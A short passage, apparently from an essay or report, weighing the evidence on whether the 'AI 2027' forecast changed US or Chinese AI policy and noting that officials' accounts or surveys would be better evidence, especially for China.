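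In September 2026, President Trump's policy was still what Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls an "accelerationist AI doctrine". So if *AI 2027* made Vance more cautious, this hadn't led the administration to slow American AI. Trump's policy also doesn't show that the scenario encouraged racing. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, says the United States built its entire national policy around the idea that AGI was close, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were promoting that idea too. The agreement to hold talks with China came after *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that the scenario led to it.

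Better evidence would come from officials' accounts of what changed their minds, or from surveys of their views before and after reading the scenario. This evidence is most lacking for China. Many of the first Chinese news reports left out DeepCent and the race, so they probably did little to alarm their readers. But Chinese officials could have read the original, and their reaction would matter most in assessing the criticism that the forecast encourages both countries to race.
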